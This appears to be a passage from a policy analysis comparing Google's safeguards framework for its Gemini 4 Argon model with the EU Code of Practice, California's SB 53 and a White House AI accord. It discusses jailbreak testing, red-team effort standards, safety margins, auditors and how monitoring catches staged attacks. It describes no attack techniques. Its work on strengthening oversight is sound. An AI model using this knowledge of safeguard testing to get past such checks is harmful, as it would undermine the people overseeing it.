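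The audit covers the marketing and the card, not the Safety and Security Report, where a comparison of safeguards would belong. A performance table could not support such a comparison, because a rival may score lower on coding and still have reached the cyber CCL, or score higher and have much better safeguards. OpenAI had already rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, so Google had at least one candidate for a comparably dangerous model. Google would also have needed evidence that Astra's safeguards were weaker than Argon's.

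The Stochastic Parrot found an outside check for only one of Google's headline claims, Argon's lead on the Vals Index, a ranking of model performance. Argon led by 1.9 points over a model that Google had left off its chart. The safeguards deserve at least as much outside checking. An independent team could attack the public version of Argon with a fixed budget and report how often it succeeded, how severe the jailbreaks were and how long Google took to fix them, without publishing the jailbreaks themselves.

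## What laws and outside reviewers require

Google does not have to publish its argument for releasing a model, but European Union regulators can now ask to see it. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks, and adds further duties for the most advanced models. California also has a law on frontier models, and in September 2026 Google signed a voluntary agreement with the White House.

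Most of the rules that now apply to Google let the company choose its own safety limits rather than setting them for it. A food-safety law could similarly require every restaurant to choose a maximum fridge temperature, write it down and keep to it, or it could set a maximum of 5°C for all of them. Under the first law, an inspector could punish a restaurant that ignored its own limit, but not one that chose 15°C and kept to it.

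### What the EU Code requires

The AI Act describes the duties for advanced models in broad terms. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed way to meet them. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. Signing does not in itself prove compliance. Google said in July 2025 that it would sign.

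A signatory must describe and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For certain named risks, it must define "measurable" capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. Google's CCLs serve as such tiers, though it is debatable whether they are measurable when "severe" harm is undefined.

The signatory must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. The Code doesn't define "acceptable" by a number of deaths or a yearly chance of an attack, and it lets companies estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A company with a lenient standard could therefore satisfy much of this part of the Code by writing the standard down and defending it well.

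The Code also requires an "appropriate" safety margin, which must allow for the chance that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests underestimated it, or that attackers get around the safeguards. Google's list of factors for judging misuse safeguards includes much of this, but Google says only that its staff "could" consider those factors, whereas signatories to the Code must include a margin.

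Suppose, in the example with 200 groups, that a company allows one extra incident a year and its tests suggest its safeguards stop 95% of groups. The model then adds 0.9 incidents a year, just under the limit. If real attackers get through twice as often as the testers did, it adds 1.8. To leave room for an error of that size, the company would need safeguards that stop about 97% of groups in testing. The Code calls for some margin, but the company chooses its size and the limit of one incident.

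The Code also requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. Unlike Deployment Level 2 in version 1.0 of the Framework, it does not call for a robustness target.

Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to test their models and estimate risks, and this requirement comes closest to an outside standard. If one developer finds a much better way to test for biological risks, the others cannot keep using an older method just because their policies specify it. But the requirement applies mainly to methods, not to how much risk a company may accept.

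### Where the Code is stricter than the Framework

Under the Code, a company may continue to develop, use or sell a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. If the risk from a model already on the market becomes too high, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". The Framework does not commit Google to withdrawing a model, and it lets Google keep training one that has failed its review. However, Google could argue under the Code too that further training adds little risk.

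The Code is also firmer about the security of model weights. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop, which must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. The security level Google recommends for its misuse CCLs did not cover insiders until version 3.1. The Code may be one reason for that change, although Google's explanation mentions only the threats.

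A signatory can substitute its own security measures for some of those listed in the Code, but it must explain to the regulator how its measures achieve the same objectives. The Framework does not require such an explanation when Google departs from RAND's benchmarks.

The Code also has a competitor clause, but it is much narrower than Google's. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. In the example with five developers, the four at SL3 could not claim this exemption by pointing to the fifth, because its weights are still private, though badly protected. The four could try to lower their own Security Goals, but they would have to defend the new goals on the merits.

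The Code also presumes that a company has divided responsibility for risk properly if, among other things, it assigns oversight to a specific board committee or independent body, and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. Google's description of its internal reviewers does not include that separation.

### What the regulator and outside evaluators can see

The biggest difference concerns the argument for release. Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report has to include:

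- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
- all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples from each relevant test

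The report the Code requires is close to a safety case, though its claims don't have to form an explicit tree. The company must list in advance the conditions that would require an update, and update the report if one of them occurs. The Framework doesn't require Google to state in advance what would make it reopen a safety case. The Code also requires a company to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions.

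The Code requires developers to justify a model's risk whether or not the model has reached a CCL. The Framework leaves unclear whether Gemini 4 Argon needed a safety case, but if Google follows the Code and has put Argon on the EU market, it must give the AI Office a written argument either way.

Companies should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except for national security. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must supply the justification for the risk without delay. Companies publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken the companies' safeguards.

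After releasing a model, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access lets evaluators measure how much the safeguards achieve, which they could not do with the public version alone. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. It does not have to provide this access if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing reference model.

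These evaluators supply evidence but don't decide whether to release the model. Even if an evaluator showed that a jailbreak works on half of all dangerous requests, the company would still decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and would then have to defend that decision to the AI Office.

The Code is also more specific about emergencies than the Framework, which sets no deadline for telling governments about a dangerous model. A signatory to the Code must normally make an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and within ten days for a death.

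### How the EU can enforce its rules

The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, impose fines and require a company to take a model off the market.

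The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with sales of $350 billion a year, 3% is $10.5 billion. That is large enough to affect whether the company adopts a safeguard that it pays for but that mostly benefits the public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before enforcement began and thought the requests showed that it now expected companies to be ready.

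These powers could eventually produce an outside standard. If the AI Office reviewed a company's justification and decided that the remaining risk was too high, the company would have to answer to someone other than its own reviewers. A series of such decisions could show how much risk the Office considers acceptable, much as court rulings give meaning to a word like "reasonable". But companies would learn little from decisions that stayed confidential, and the Office would need enough expertise to challenge the developers' estimates.

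It would also need to hear about problems in time. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach at Hugging Face from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their frontier models, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says the framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. This includes how the company reviews whether its mitigations are adequate when it decides to deploy a model or use it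 extensively internally, and how it uses third parties to assess those mitigations.

Unlike the Framework, SB 53 gives a numerical threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This sets how large a harm a developer's framework must address, but not how likely that harm may be or what share of attacks the safeguards must stop. For example, no figure in the law would rule out a published framework that accepted a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe.

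The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that lawmakers cut from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failing to publish the framework and failing to report a critical safety incident as examples of violations. Because the law requires developers to implement their frameworks as well as publish them, a company that breaks its own framework also risks a penalty. A company with sales of $350 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 90 seconds, so the penalty alone is unlikely to influence a major release. Bad publicity or a finding that the company broke the law might matter more.

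SB 53 therefore makes some of Google's voluntary promises legally binding, but promises about procedure are much easier to enforce than promises about results. If Google released a model at the CBRN CCL to the public without its reviewers' approval, the Attorney General would have a clear case. If the reviewers had approved the release because they judged the risk "acceptable", the Attorney General would have to argue that Google had misapplied a word it never defined.

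A numerical standard would be much easier to enforce. If Google had promised that at most 0.1% of attacks would succeed, then released a model after tests in which 0.2% did, anyone with the test results could see the breach. The law gives companies a reason to keep their standards vague, because a precise promise exposes them to penalties that a vague one would not. There is no sign that this explains Google's wording. Google dropped the robustness target seven months before SB 53 became law, and removed the last figures from its CCLs a week before.

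The law also gives the public less information about models that a company uses only internally. According to the same legislative analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. Companies instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Much of the danger from AI research and misalignment arises inside the company, so state officials may know more about it than anyone else outside Google.

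### The White House Accord

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day before Google announced Argon. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI also joined. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

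The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

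According to passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so the auditor measures them against the company's own target. If Google designed its monitoring to catch 50% of staged attacks and it caught 52%, the auditor could truthfully report that it worked as intended, even if a safe release required 95%.

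Such an audit would still be useful because outsiders mostly have to rely on Google's own claims about how well each safeguard works. An auditor who found that the monitoring missed twice as many attacks as Google had assumed would undermine the safety case without having to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the White House met the six companies and announced some, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, carried by The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

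The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the minimum standards. They can start by checking companies' existing controls, but at first there may be no agreed minimum to check them against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is also unclear whether the minimum will be the same for every company. The word "internal" suggests that each could write its own, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

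The White House's December statement also describes the auditor's job differently: to "monitor model safety". An auditor with that job might tell Google that a model is too dangerous to release, whereas one who checks whether controls operate as intended would have no reason to. Companies' contracts with their auditors will probably determine which job the auditors do.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that the Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be hired to assess them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Customers might then mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the objection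 is sound. At Google, for example, an audit limited to refusals and monitoring would leave out the security of the model weights.

The differences between the three sets of rules are easiest to see in three simple cases.

| What the company does | EU Code | SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sets no standard for its safeguards | It breaks the Code, and the AI Office can investigate under the AI Act | It risks a penalty for an incomplete framework | It breaks a voluntary promise |
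| It sets a weak standard and meets it | It must justify the standard, and the AI Office can challenge it | It probably complies | The auditor can report that the controls work as intended |
| It sets a strict standard and misses it | It must reduce the risk before going ahead | It risks a penalty for breaking its own framework | The auditor reports the failure, and the board committee oversees repairs |

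Only the EU has a clear way to challenge a weak standard that a company follows faithfully. Even there, the regulator has no published figure to apply and would have to argue each case.

### Measuring jailbreaks in the same way

An auditor or regulator would need a common measure of strength to compare companies' safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, published a scale for grading jailbreaks in November 2026. Shared grades could help, because a company using its own method can call a jailbreak "minor" when another company would call it serious.

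A jailbreak's grade does not by itself measure how strong a model's safeguards are. Suppose red teams find one jailbreak of the worst grade in each of two models, after 20 hours on one model and 2,000 hours on the other. Both jailbreaks get the same grade, although the second model is far harder to misuse. A company could also get a good result by hiring a weak red team that finds nothing serious.

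To compare safeguards, testers would have to combine the grades with a standard amount of effort. An independent team of known skill could attack every company's model for the same number of hours and report the worst jailbreak it found. The AI Office, or the auditors hired under the Accord, could then require, for example, that a model withstand 1,000 hours of attack without a jailbreak of the worst grade. They could choose the number of hours using Clymer and colleagues' method, which converts the time attackers need into an estimate of expected harm, but someone would still have to decide how much expected harm to allow.
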